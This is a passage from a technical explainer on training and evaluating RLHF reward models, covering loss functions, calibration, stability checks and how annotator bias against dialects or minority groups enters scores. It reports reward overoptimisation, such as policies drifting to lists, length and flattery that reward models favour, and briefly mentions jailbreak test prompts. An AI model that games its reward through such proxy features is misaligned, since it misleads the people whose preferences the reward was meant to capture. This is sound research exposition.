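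A starting model that does well on mathematics or code can still make a poor reward model. In the NVIDIA experiments, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 46% on RewardBench in its "thinking" mode, which writes out its reasoning before answering, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 93%. Turning the mode off raised Qwen3's score to 92%. The team hypothesizes that the low score arose because developers had tuned Qwen3 mainly for reasoning. The reward model also inherits values from the starting model, and benchmarks like RewardBench do not measure them.

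A high learning rate lets the network fit the labels quickly, but it can also overwrite useful knowledge from earlier training. Larger models usually get lower rates, and a new head on a frozen model can take a much higher one.

| | Starting model | Pairs per batch | Learning rate | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OR Else* | 1 billion, frozen | 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| *CRISP* | 0.6 billion | 32 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
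| *CRISP* | 4 billion | 32 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 72 billion | 256 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

The usual advice is to make only one pass, or epoch, over the data, because on a second pass the network can start to memorise which answers won. *RLBFF* (2025) states that Bradley-Terry reward models are known to overfit after one epoch, and NVIDIA's team also got its best results from one. Malik and colleagues, who trained 120 reward models, found that a second epoch sometimes helps. Their test asks a reward model to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score about 25. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 60.0 after one epoch, 63.5 after two and 61.9 after three. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, its score fell from 55.6 to 52.9 and then 49.8. A second pass is therefore worth trying at a low learning rate, with some labelled pairs held out to check the result.

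**Batches.** Lambert describes what happened when OpenAI shuffled the pairs from InstructGPT's rankings into the dataset as if they were independent: the reward model overfitted. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so a single pass over the shuffled data trains on every answer eight separate times. OpenAI's solution was to put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and average their losses:

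loss = −[2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))] × sum of log sigmoid(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all pairs

Here *K* is the number of answers. Each prompt now produces one update, and the network has to score each answer only once instead of eight times. The averaging also makes every prompt count equally. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would have six times the weight of one with four.

Batch size itself seems to matter less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of open reward models, raised it from 256 pairs to 10,240 and cut computing costs by about 35% with no change in final performance. But that project had 26 million pairs. With NVIDIA's 82,000, batches of 10,240 would leave only eight updates per pass through the data.

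### Close calls

Standard training discards two kinds of information: how strongly an annotator preferred an answer, and how evenly several annotators split. One way to use it is to subtract a margin *m* from the gap:

loss = −log sigmoid(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − *m*)

For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the reward gap, with larger margins for stronger preferences. In the tenant example, a margin of 1 turns the gap of 0.5 into −0.5 and raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.97, so training keeps widening the gap. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale.

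In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) instead set the margin by how closely repeated judgments of a pair agreed. They had a language model judge each training pair ten times, and used a margin of 1 for a unanimous result, 0.4 for a seven-to-three split and 0 for an even one. For the test, three people estimated how ten others would divide on each of 150 new pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several good answers, and hardly changed for prompts with one right answer. The test is small, and the margins depend on a language model's estimates of how people disagree, so a margin will be too large if the estimate understates a minority's disagreement.

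A soft label is more direct, replacing the single winner with the share of votes in the average loss that Lin and colleagues wrote down. If seven of ten annotators choose the small-claims answer, the force at a gap of 0.5 is 0.7 − 0.62 = 0.08, instead of 0.38 for a single vote. Training stops widening the gap at 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% preference. With a margin, the gap no longer matches the vote share. A margin of 0.4 on all ten votes gives a best-fitting gap of 1.04, which corresponds to 74%. Soft labels seem the better choice where several people have judged each pair, but few datasets have enough votes.

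Lin and colleagues did the opposite and removed close calls. They trained a first reward model, used it to measure the reward gap in every training pair, and discarded the pairs with small gaps. Policies trained with the resulting reward models did better in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The researchers also had GPT-4 relabel 512 pairs 12 times each. It gave the same label all 12 times for fewer than 40% of the pairs with the smallest gaps and more than half of those with the largest. Small gaps therefore indicate uncertain labels, but they also occur where groups of people want different things, so this filter could remove minority preferences much as filtering annotators by agreement does.

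### Regularisation

Regularisation is any measure that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The simplest is to stop training early. Ahrabian and colleagues saved a copy of each model every 20 updates and kept the one that did best on held-out pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists a length penalty and reward centring, which subtracts a running average from the scores to keep them near zero.

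Other methods give the network a second task, so that it isn't trained only to reproduce the labels. One of them, GRM, trains the network to keep generating text while it learns to score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that these two goals conflict, which makes training unstable and sensitive to how much weight each receives. They instead added a second head that predicts separate ratings for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Both heads share the same language model, so training on the ratings also changes the hidden states from which the main head computes its score.

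The reward models were then tested on prompts unlike those in the training data, using best-of-*n* sampling. In this standard method, which requires no further training, a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As *n* grew, GRM's picks got worse, while the two-headed model's picks improved. A larger reward model, not people, rated the answers, so the result shows better agreement with that model's preferences. If the same annotators supply the ratings and the choices, both heads may learn the same social bias.

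### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

According to Sun and colleagues, the formula assumes that every answer has one fixed value, the same for everybody. Each annotator is assumed to perceive that value plus a personal deviation, and to pick the answer that seems better. The difference between an annotator's deviations on two answers is assumed to be random and to follow the same bell-shaped curve, centred on zero, for every pair.

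Because each answer gets a single score, the gaps between scores must add up. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, each gap is 0.85, so the gap between A and C is 1.69 and the model predicts that 84% prefer A to C. But if 70% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other 30% rank them C, B, A, only 70% prefer A to C, and no set of scores fits all three comparisons. With equal numbers of labels for each comparison, the best compromise predicts 64% for A over B and for B over C, and 76% for A over C, instead of 70% for each.

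Annotators' combined preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. If a third of them rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best the reward model can do is give all three answers the same score.

A single gap also does not show who disagrees. If 70 per cent of labels favour A over B, everyone may lean towards A and sometimes pick B, or one group may always pick A and another always B. The gap is 0.85 in both cases. In the second case, a policy trained to raise its score will move towards A and away from what the smaller group wants.

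The most important assumption for systemic bias is that annotators' personal deviations centre on zero. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is in a regional dialect and the annotators all tend to mark dialect down by 0.85. About 70% of them will choose the other answer, and the reward model will learn a gap of 0.85, as if that answer were better. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons and some technical conditions, the fitted scores converge on the true values up to an added constant. If annotators share a deduction, the scores would instead converge on the true values minus that deduction.

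### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues respond to some of these objections. Developers often need a reward model only to identify the best answer, and for that the probabilities can be wrong as long as the order is right. Replacing scores of 0, 2 and 3 with their squares, 0, 4 and 9, changes every gap but not the order. They call this property order consistency. On this view, the Bradley-Terry model is one convenient way to learn an order, and an ordinary classifier can learn one too. The classifier learns to predict from a single answer whether that answer won its comparison, and its output serves as the score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs and present the classifier as a more flexible alternative.

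The argument holds even if real choices don't follow the sigmoid curve exactly, but it doesn't help with the circle of preferences, where the group has no order to recover. It also assumes that annotators pick the truly better answer at least half the time, and more often when the difference is larger. A shared bias can break this assumption. If the dialect answer is better by 0.3 but annotators mark it down by 0.85, 63% of them choose the worse answer, and the fitted model scores that answer 0.55 higher.

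Sun and colleagues make their claim for methods that select among sampled answers, and for simple decision problems called contextual bandits. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose one style of answer always scores 2, while another scores 0 half the time and 3 the other half. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Squaring every score keeps the individual answers in the same order but changes the averages to 4 and 4.5, so training would favour the second style. Scale also matters, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

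Some reinforcement learning methods remove part of this problem. For each prompt, NVIDIA's team had the policy write eight answers, subtracted the average score from each answer's score, and divided the result by the spread of the scores. This cancels any constant added to all eight scores and any change in their scale, but not a distortion like squaring.

Experiments confirm that a reward model can score well on a ranking test and still barely improve the policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand. A reward model built on Tulu itself scored only 49.8 on their ranking test but raised the policy's average to 60.2. One built on a different chat model scored 72.9 on the ranking test but raised the average only to 54.5. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to whether the reward model and the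 policy share a lineage. They advise developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model on a model related to their policy, instead of downloading the top-ranked reward model.

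## Checking that the reward model is stable

A reward model is stable if its judgements change little with the random seed, the data sample, the annotators or the wording of the answers. The random seed is a number that sets the random parts of training, such as the reward head's initial weights and the order of the pairs. Developers can check accuracy, calibration and the effect of rewording on a single reward model. They have to train several to measure the effect of the seed, the data and the annotators. A final check requires training a new policy.

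### Accuracy and its margin of error

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the annotator's choice the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, and disagreement among annotators keeps the maximum below 100%. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time. If they split in the same proportion on every pair, a perfect reward model would match 84% of single labels. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, it would match only 73%. Accuracy in the seventies may therefore be close to the best possible. A large drop in accuracy from the training pairs to the held-out pairs suggests that the network has memorised labels. The held-out pairs should also come from different prompts. Ouyang and colleagues divided their data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

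A test on a limited number of pairs gives only an estimate. For *n* independent pairs and an accuracy of *p*, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At 75% accuracy, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points either way on a test set of 2,000 pairs, but 6.0 points for a group of annotators who supplied only 200 of those pairs.

Pairs in real datasets are rarely independent, because each annotator labels many of them. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of pairs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pairs per annotator and ρ is the correlation between results for the same annotator. Suppose 40 annotators label 50 pairs each and the correlation is 0.05. The 2,000 pairs then carry as much information as about 580 independent ones, and the margin grows to 3.5 points.

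To compare two reward models, it helps to test both on the same pairs and count the pairs that only one gets right. If only model A is right on 120 of 2,000 pairs and only model B is right on 80, A leads by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. Testing each model on its own set of 2,000 pairs would give a margin of 2.7 points, too wide to tell the models apart.

The same caution applies to public rankings. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six categories, the smallest with only 102, so the margin of error on an overall score is roughly 2 points. In the results that Malik and colleagues published in June 2025, the models ranked eighth to fifteenth all scored between 75.3 and 76.7, so their order could easily be due to chance.

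### Calibration

The gap between two answers' rewards implies a probability that annotators will prefer one to the other, and a reward model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often they do. Among pairs where it predicts a 70% chance for one answer, that answer should win about 70% of the time. To check this, the developer sorts held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the actual win rate. The expected calibration error, one of the measures in *RewardUQ* (2026), is the average size of these differences, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

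Suppose a reward model's predicted win rates average 70% in one bin and 90% in a second bin of equal size, but the answers actually win 64% and 81% of the time. The expected calibration error is 7.5 points, and the model is overconfident. Dividing all its scores by 1.5 corrects both bins without changing any ranking, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Each bin needs several hundred pairs, since a bin of 200 has a margin of error of about 6 points. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends the method to choosing the best of four answers.

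*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) checked the calibration of reward models for an early Anthropic assistant. Reward models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated, while those also trained on harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident. Calibration got worse at high scores, the range that a policy moves towards in training. The researchers add that the scores predict users' preferences only if those users are "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

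Reading the pairs that a reward model gets most confidently wrong is also useful. Bai and colleagues found three such pairs on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In each, the reward model scored a polished but misleading answer much higher than one that admitted ignorance.

A reward model can be well calibrated overall and still make large errors for particular groups. Suppose 80% of a majority group choose an answer but only 20% of a minority group do, and the minority makes up a sixth of the annotators. A prediction of 70% matches the overall share, but is wrong by 10 points for the majority and 50 for the minority.

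### Rewording

A reward model should give an answer about the same score after a rewording that keeps its meaning. To test this, developers can have a language model paraphrase the prompt and both answers in each preference pair, check a sample of the paraphrases by hand, and count how often the reward model's ranking flips. The flip rate is more informative than the drop in accuracy, which can hide flips in opposite directions. If rewording turns 10% of pairs from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 5 points, although 15% of the rankings have changed.

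*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on pairs from the original RewardBench after applying 28 kinds of change. Some changes imitate everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases. Others are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of a faulty one. Both large and small models lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

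In the benchmark's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always put the final answer in a box, and the wrong one always put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, reward model accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Some of the original accuracy evidently came from recognising the format.

The researchers then trained a reward model with an extra penalty, the squared difference between its scores for an answer and for a paraphrase of that answer. On ordinary chat, paraphrasing lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 5.0 points and the new one's by 1.4. Averaged over all the changes, the drops were 15.3 and 7.9 points. The new model also handled changes that weren't in its training data, but its accuracy on the original chat pairs was 90.5%, compared with 93.6% for the standard model. When each model picked the best of 64 answers, a language model acting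 as judge preferred the new model's picks in up to 59% of cases.

### Retraining with other seeds and data

Two reward models with the same accuracy may rank many pairs differently. If both are right on 75% of pairs, they could disagree on anywhere from none of the pairs, if they make the same mistakes, to half of them, if their mistakes never overlap. Developers should train the model about five times with the same recipe but different seeds, then on different samples of the data, and compute the share of pairs on which every two runs disagree.

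*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a project on choosing which answers to label, measured how much the seed affects scores on RewardBench 2. The researchers trained a reward model with five different seeds, then five times with the same seed, when only small differences in hardware rounding could change the result. The table gives the average improvement over the starting model, in points, and the standard deviation, which measures how far runs typically fall from the average.

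| Category | Five seeds | One seed, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 34.4 ± 1.9 | 36.3 ± 0.5 |
| Precise instructions | 9.5 ± 3.1 | 12.8 ± 0.7 |
| Mathematics | 14.5 ± 3.0 | 14.5 ± 0.7 |
| Safety | 45.3 ± 3.6 | 54.6 ± 0.6 |
| Focus | 49.5 ± 2.9 | 44.4 ± 0.6 |
| Ties | 25.3 ± 7.2 | 25.2 ± 0.8 |
| Overall | 29.8 ± 1.1 | 29.2 ± 0.4 |

With a standard deviation of 1.1 in the overall score, chance alone can separate two recipes by about 3 points if a developer tries each only once. Scores in individual categories vary more. The repeated seed's overall score was within a point of the average, but its improvement on safety was 9 points larger than the average across the five seeds. A developer who trained only with that seed would have overestimated how well the recipe handles safety.

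Scores varied most between seeds in the Ties category, which contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one without large gaps among the right ones. The seed seems to matter most where the labels give little reason to prefer one answer.

In an older experiment, reported in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues also varied the starting model. They pretrained the same language model five times with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each version. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, up to 3 billion parameters. On held-out pairs of summaries, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new summaries,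 they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. Most developers have only one version of their starting model, so retraining the reward model from it will probably understate how uncertain the scores are.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that even ten reward heads on one frozen language model gave the same answer quite different scores. The gap between two answers' scores also varied from head to head, so the heads differed by more than an added constant. Some of this variation may come from their random initial weights, because the heads were trained for only half a pass through the data.

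Developers can also combine several reward models into an ensemble, usually by averaging their scores. Each model can add its own constant to the scores for a prompt, so Eisenstein and colleagues first kept the scores centred near zero. They then chose summaries by best-of-*n* sampling and compared them with the policy's unselected summaries. Summaries chosen by single reward models won 85.3% of comparisons on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from one pretraining run and 90% for ensembles from different pretraining runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so these figures may be too high. A second judge, not trained on that data, also preferred the ensembles' choices.

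Banerjee and colleagues strengthen the KL penalty for answers on which the reward models disagree. In a simulation with three possible answers, taking the size of the uncertainty into account cut the chance that training made the policy worse from 39% to 0.15%. However, the simulation assumes that errors in the scores are random and centre on zero.

### Leaving annotators out

A reward model may depend on the habits of a few people. To check for this, developers can leave some annotators out of training and measure the model's accuracy on their labels. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth, using three seeds. Accuracy was 69.6% (± 0.9) on labels from the annotators left out and 72.4% (± 0.4) on labels from those used in training.

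A drop of 2.8 points is small, which suggests that no handful of annotators determined the scores. A much larger drop would have meant that the reward model had learned personal tastes. But with about 40 annotators, each group had only about eight people, and everyone came from the same two suppliers. A harder test would leave out everyone from one country or one supplier. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets allow this test by country.

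### Answers from a newly trained policy

As training goes on, a policy can start to write answers unlike any that the annotators compared. Bai and colleagues devised a test for this in 2022. They split their preference labels into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and used the second to score the policy's answers during training. They did this with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case the two reward models gave similar scores at first, but later the second gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models were more robust.

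If the training score keeps rising while the second reward model's score levels off or falls, that is a sign of overoptimisation. If the two scores rise together, the result is less conclusive, because both reward models may make the same mistakes, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the two reward models started from language models with the same pretraining data, which may have hidden part of the problem.

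Experiments show that reward models in an ensemble can fail in the same way. In one dataset of chat answers, only about 8% of the answers were lists, and annotators chose them no more often than other answers. After a policy was trained against an ensemble of five reward models, about half of its answers were lists. Training against each model separately gave a similar result for three of the five. Because the models agreed with one another, the problem could not be detected by looking for disagreement between them.

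Developers should therefore also track simple features of the policy's answers, such as length and the use of lists. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer and longer answers, while lengths stayed much steadier with a 72-billion-parameter one. The most direct check is to have people compare answers from the policy at several points in training. Bai and colleagues consider this the rigorous method, but it is slow and expensive. Still, a few hundred new labels are enough to detect a large fall in the reward model's accuracy.

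### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Many developers choose a reward model by its benchmark score because training a policy with every candidate takes a lot of compute. This works well for best-of-*n* sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven standard tests. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the resulting performance was 0.87, so the scores account for about three quarters of the variation in performance.

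Benchmark scores are much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. In the same paper's experiments with 17 reward models, very low scores roughly predicted a weak policy. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided they shared the policy's lineage and were trained on similar prompts.

Other studies have also found that reward models with high benchmark scores can give poor results in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models of the time, those that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out a judgement instead of giving only a score. They did about equally well on benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily when each was used to train a copy of the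 same 8-billion-parameter policy. But one policy kept improving on outside tests, while the other's performance collapsed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tried labelling its data with the reward model that had topped RewardBench 2 in 2025, and the language models trained on those labels got significantly worse.

One reason is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some ranking errors do no harm in training and a few help. Its measures weight errors by the damage they do. They usually predict the policy's performance better than plain accuracy does, though they sometimes still predict it poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores match policy quality much more closely than those of other benchmarks.

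For now, it makes sense to use benchmarks to rule out weak reward models and then train a small policy with each of the remaining candidates. A high rank does not necessarily mean less social bias.

### When every model has the same skew

Suppose again that annotators all mark dialect down by 0.85, so that 70% of them reject a dialect answer that is as good as the alternative. A developer trains 25 reward models with different seeds and samples of the data. The models' score gaps between the two answers scatter around 0.85, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.5. Averaging the 25 models reduces the random error to about 0.1 but leaves the deduction at 0.85.

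The other checks don't detect the bias against dialect either. When annotators compare a dialect answer with a standard English one, 70% choose the standard one. The reward model predicts this rate, so its calibration is perfect. Its accuracy on these pairs is 70%, the highest that single labels allow, and is the same for annotators left out of training, because they also mark dialect down. Paraphrasing may not help, because a language model asked to reword a dialect answer may well put it into standard English. If the developer trains a reward model on each half of the labels, both learn to mark dialect down, so both give higher scores as the policy stops using it.

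*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If the errors of an ensemble's members average to zero, adding members brings the policy closer to the one that the true reward would produce. If the members share a bias, adding members instead brings the policy closer to the one that best fits the biased average. To find the deduction, a developer needs evidence from outside these labels, such as scores for the same answer written with and without dialect.

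## How bias gets into the reward: skewed labels and the starting model

In the dialect example, all annotators mark dialect down. Bias can also enter when groups of annotators prefer different answers and one group supplies most of the labels, or when a superficial feature of the text happens to correlate with winning answers. Some preferences also come from the starting model and exist before training on the labels begins.

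### Two groups and one score

Suppose two groups of annotators compare answer A with answer B. Group 1 gives 80% of the labels and chooses A 90% of the time. Group 2 gives the other 20% and chooses A only 20% of the time. The share of all labels that favour A is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the 76% share for A, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15 in favour of A. Weighting the groups differently gives very different gaps.

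| Labels used | Share choosing A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 only | 90% | 2.20 |
| All labels as collected | 76% | 1.15 |
| Both groups weighted equally | 55% | 0.20 |
| Group 2 only | 20% | −1.39 |

A reward model fitted to the pooled labels scores A above B, which matches 90% of group 1's choices and 20% of group 2's. This can happen even if nobody in group 1 is careless or prejudiced. B would score higher only if group 2 supplied more than 57% of the labels.

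Collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't correct the skew. With 1,000 independent labels, the 95% margin of error around the 76% is 2.6 percentage points, and the fitted gap is 1.15 ± 0.15. With 100,000 labels, the margin is 0.26 points and the fitted gap is 1.15 ± 0.015. The estimate becomes more precise, but it stays 21 points above the equally weighted figure of 55%. To get closer to 55%, the developer has to recruit more people from group 2 or give their labels more weight.

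The right figure depends on who will use the language model. If group 2 makes up half of the users, the 76% reflects sampling skew. If it makes up a fifth, the 76% describes the users' opinions accurately, but the reward model still favours an answer that group 2 rejects four times out of five. A representative sample can't fix that, because the reward model gives each answer only one score. If group 2 gives few labels because of how a supplier recruits, for example by requiring a university degree, the result fits the definition of systemic bias even though nobody intended it.

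If all annotators share a bias, it can't be detected from their labels alone. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove this in *BA-DPO* for any feature that some answers have and others lack. If a constant is added to the score of every answer with the feature and subtracted from every annotator's bias towards it, the predicted probability of every choice stays the same. The labels can therefore show that one annotator favours the feature more than another does, but not whether the feature makes answers better or the whole pool is biased towards it.

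To see the effect in training, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to the answers in a public dataset, using first names that signalled gender and race. They simulated 60 annotators who, on average, added about 1 to the score of an answer with a favoured name. A language model trained directly on these labels used both kinds of name equally often at first, but by the end of training it gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96.

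### Pooled labels as an election

With more than two answers, pooling has a less obvious effect. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to people with different preferences amounts to holding an election under a voting rule called the Borda count. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. The equivalent for a chatbot's answer is its average probability of winning a comparison:

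Borda count of A = average of P(A preferred to X) over the other answers X

According to the theorem, the fitted model scores one answer above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, so the theorem is better read as describing a tendency in training than as an exact prediction.

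Under the Borda count, an answer can lose even when a majority of annotators rank it first. If 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins, although most annotators prefer A.

| | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Sixty percent of annotators prefer A to B, but B scores higher because nobody ranks it last. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B about 0.3 above A, so the reward model predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, A would have scored higher than B. The ranking of two answers can thus depend on which other answers the developer includes in the dataset.

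Annotators who understand this can exploit it. If the 60% pretended to rank C above B, the averages would become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and their favourite, A, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. Contractors paid by the task probably have little reason to do so, but users who give feedback on a product they rely on might have one.

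A label also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person who made it. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, is vital to some users and a minor distraction to the rest. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families. If mentioning the grant reduces the benefit to each of them by 1 unit and increases it for each low-income student by 20, the average user gains 3.2 units (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But 80% of the labels favour the answer that leaves the grant out, so its fitted reward is 1.39 higher.

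Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of fitting the labels can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Pooling does recover that order in one case they describe, where people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every answer. It goes wrong when disagreement concentrates on particular answers, such as those about student aid. Giving intense preferences less weight is not always bad, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a system that catered to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

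Its experiment with real labels used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer for half of the pairs and the less harmful one for the other half, but the reward model received no information about which instruction applied. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The two sets of labels reflected different aims, as labels from two groups of people might, and training on both produced a single score that compromised between them.

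### Features that go with winning answers

A reward model learns to use any property of the text that helps predict the labels, such as length in OpenAI's summary project. A longer summary usually contains more of the original post, but once the model gives higher scores for length itself, padding also raises the score.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five proxy features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of it. They then had the model rewrite the result to remove the feature, so that both versions in a pair were model rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with the rankings of four open reward models,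 all trained on the same public preference data from the company Skywork.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and the vaguer version higher in about 61%. For both jargon and vagueness, the models' scores disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. Picking the version with more jargon at random in 47.5% of pairs would have produced disagreement about 49% of the time, so the scores seem to give almost no information about when technical language suits the question.

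People and reward models agreed much more about lists. Both favored them, and the reward models did so in 89.5% of pairs. People chose the flattering version in about 50% of pairs. The reward models chose it slightly less often, but three chatbots that the researchers used as judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs.

To find out where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labelled better 54.4% of the time. Even a slight skew in the labels can become a much stronger one in the rankings. A share of 54.4% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.18, which is enough to rank the answer with jargon first every time if the two are equally good in every other way.

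A simple tilt in the training labels can't fully explain why the reward models preferred longer and vaguer responses. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and the reward models' choices was +0.36, while the correlation with people's choices was −0.12. But for length and vagueness, the correlation in the training labels was close to the one in the new human judgements, which went against both features. The starting model may also have contributed to those two preferences. The test was small, with 100 pairs per feature, so each human percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points. All the questions were in English and needed only one reply.

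Words for social groups can become proxy features in the same way, though none of the five features refers to a social group. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) developed exhaustive token search to examine which answers reward models score highly. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

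In one Gemma-based reward model, a word for Black people ranked near the bottom, among words for killers and massacres. In a Llama-based model, "homosexuals" scored lower than almost any other token, including meaningless fragments of computer code. The researchers think the cause is labels collected to make chatbots harmless. Annotators reject hateful answers, which often name minorities, so the names themselves come to predict rejection. Systems that detect hate speech are known to make the same mistake with words like "Muslim". The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a reward model without those labels.

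### Language that is rare in the data

Reward models also have to score language they hardly saw in training. If 400 of 80,000 pairs contain a dialect, the scores for answers in that dialect depend mostly on the other 99.5% of the labels and on the starting model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) describes African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, as underrepresented in the datasets common in language technology. It found that popular reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate on text converted into African American Language.

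Annotators who mark dialect down cause the reward model to penalise it consistently. When the data contains few dialect answers, however, the labels provide little information about how to score them, so the model's errors can favour the dialect in some places and penalise it in others. Labels on more dialect text, from people who know the dialect, should reduce these errors.

There is some evidence of this kind of inconsistency. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found that reward models scored isolated tokens that occur only in African American English higher than tokens that occur only in standard American English. In complete reasoning problems, however, the models often penalised the dialect, by an amount that varied with the task and the model. Mire and colleagues also got mixed results when they used texts written by people instead of automatic conversions. A test with a single topic or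 kind of text could therefore mislead.

The networks recognise what dialect sentences mean. Elle used a text-embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. Standard English sentences and their versions in five dialects had similarities above 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. The differences appeared when Elle computed the gradient that each text would produce in next-word training, using nine pretrained models. The gradients for a problem and its dialect version were less similar than those for two unrelated texts in standard English. If preference training behaves the same way, which the paper did not examine, improvements learned from standard English labels would carry over poorly to dialect answers.

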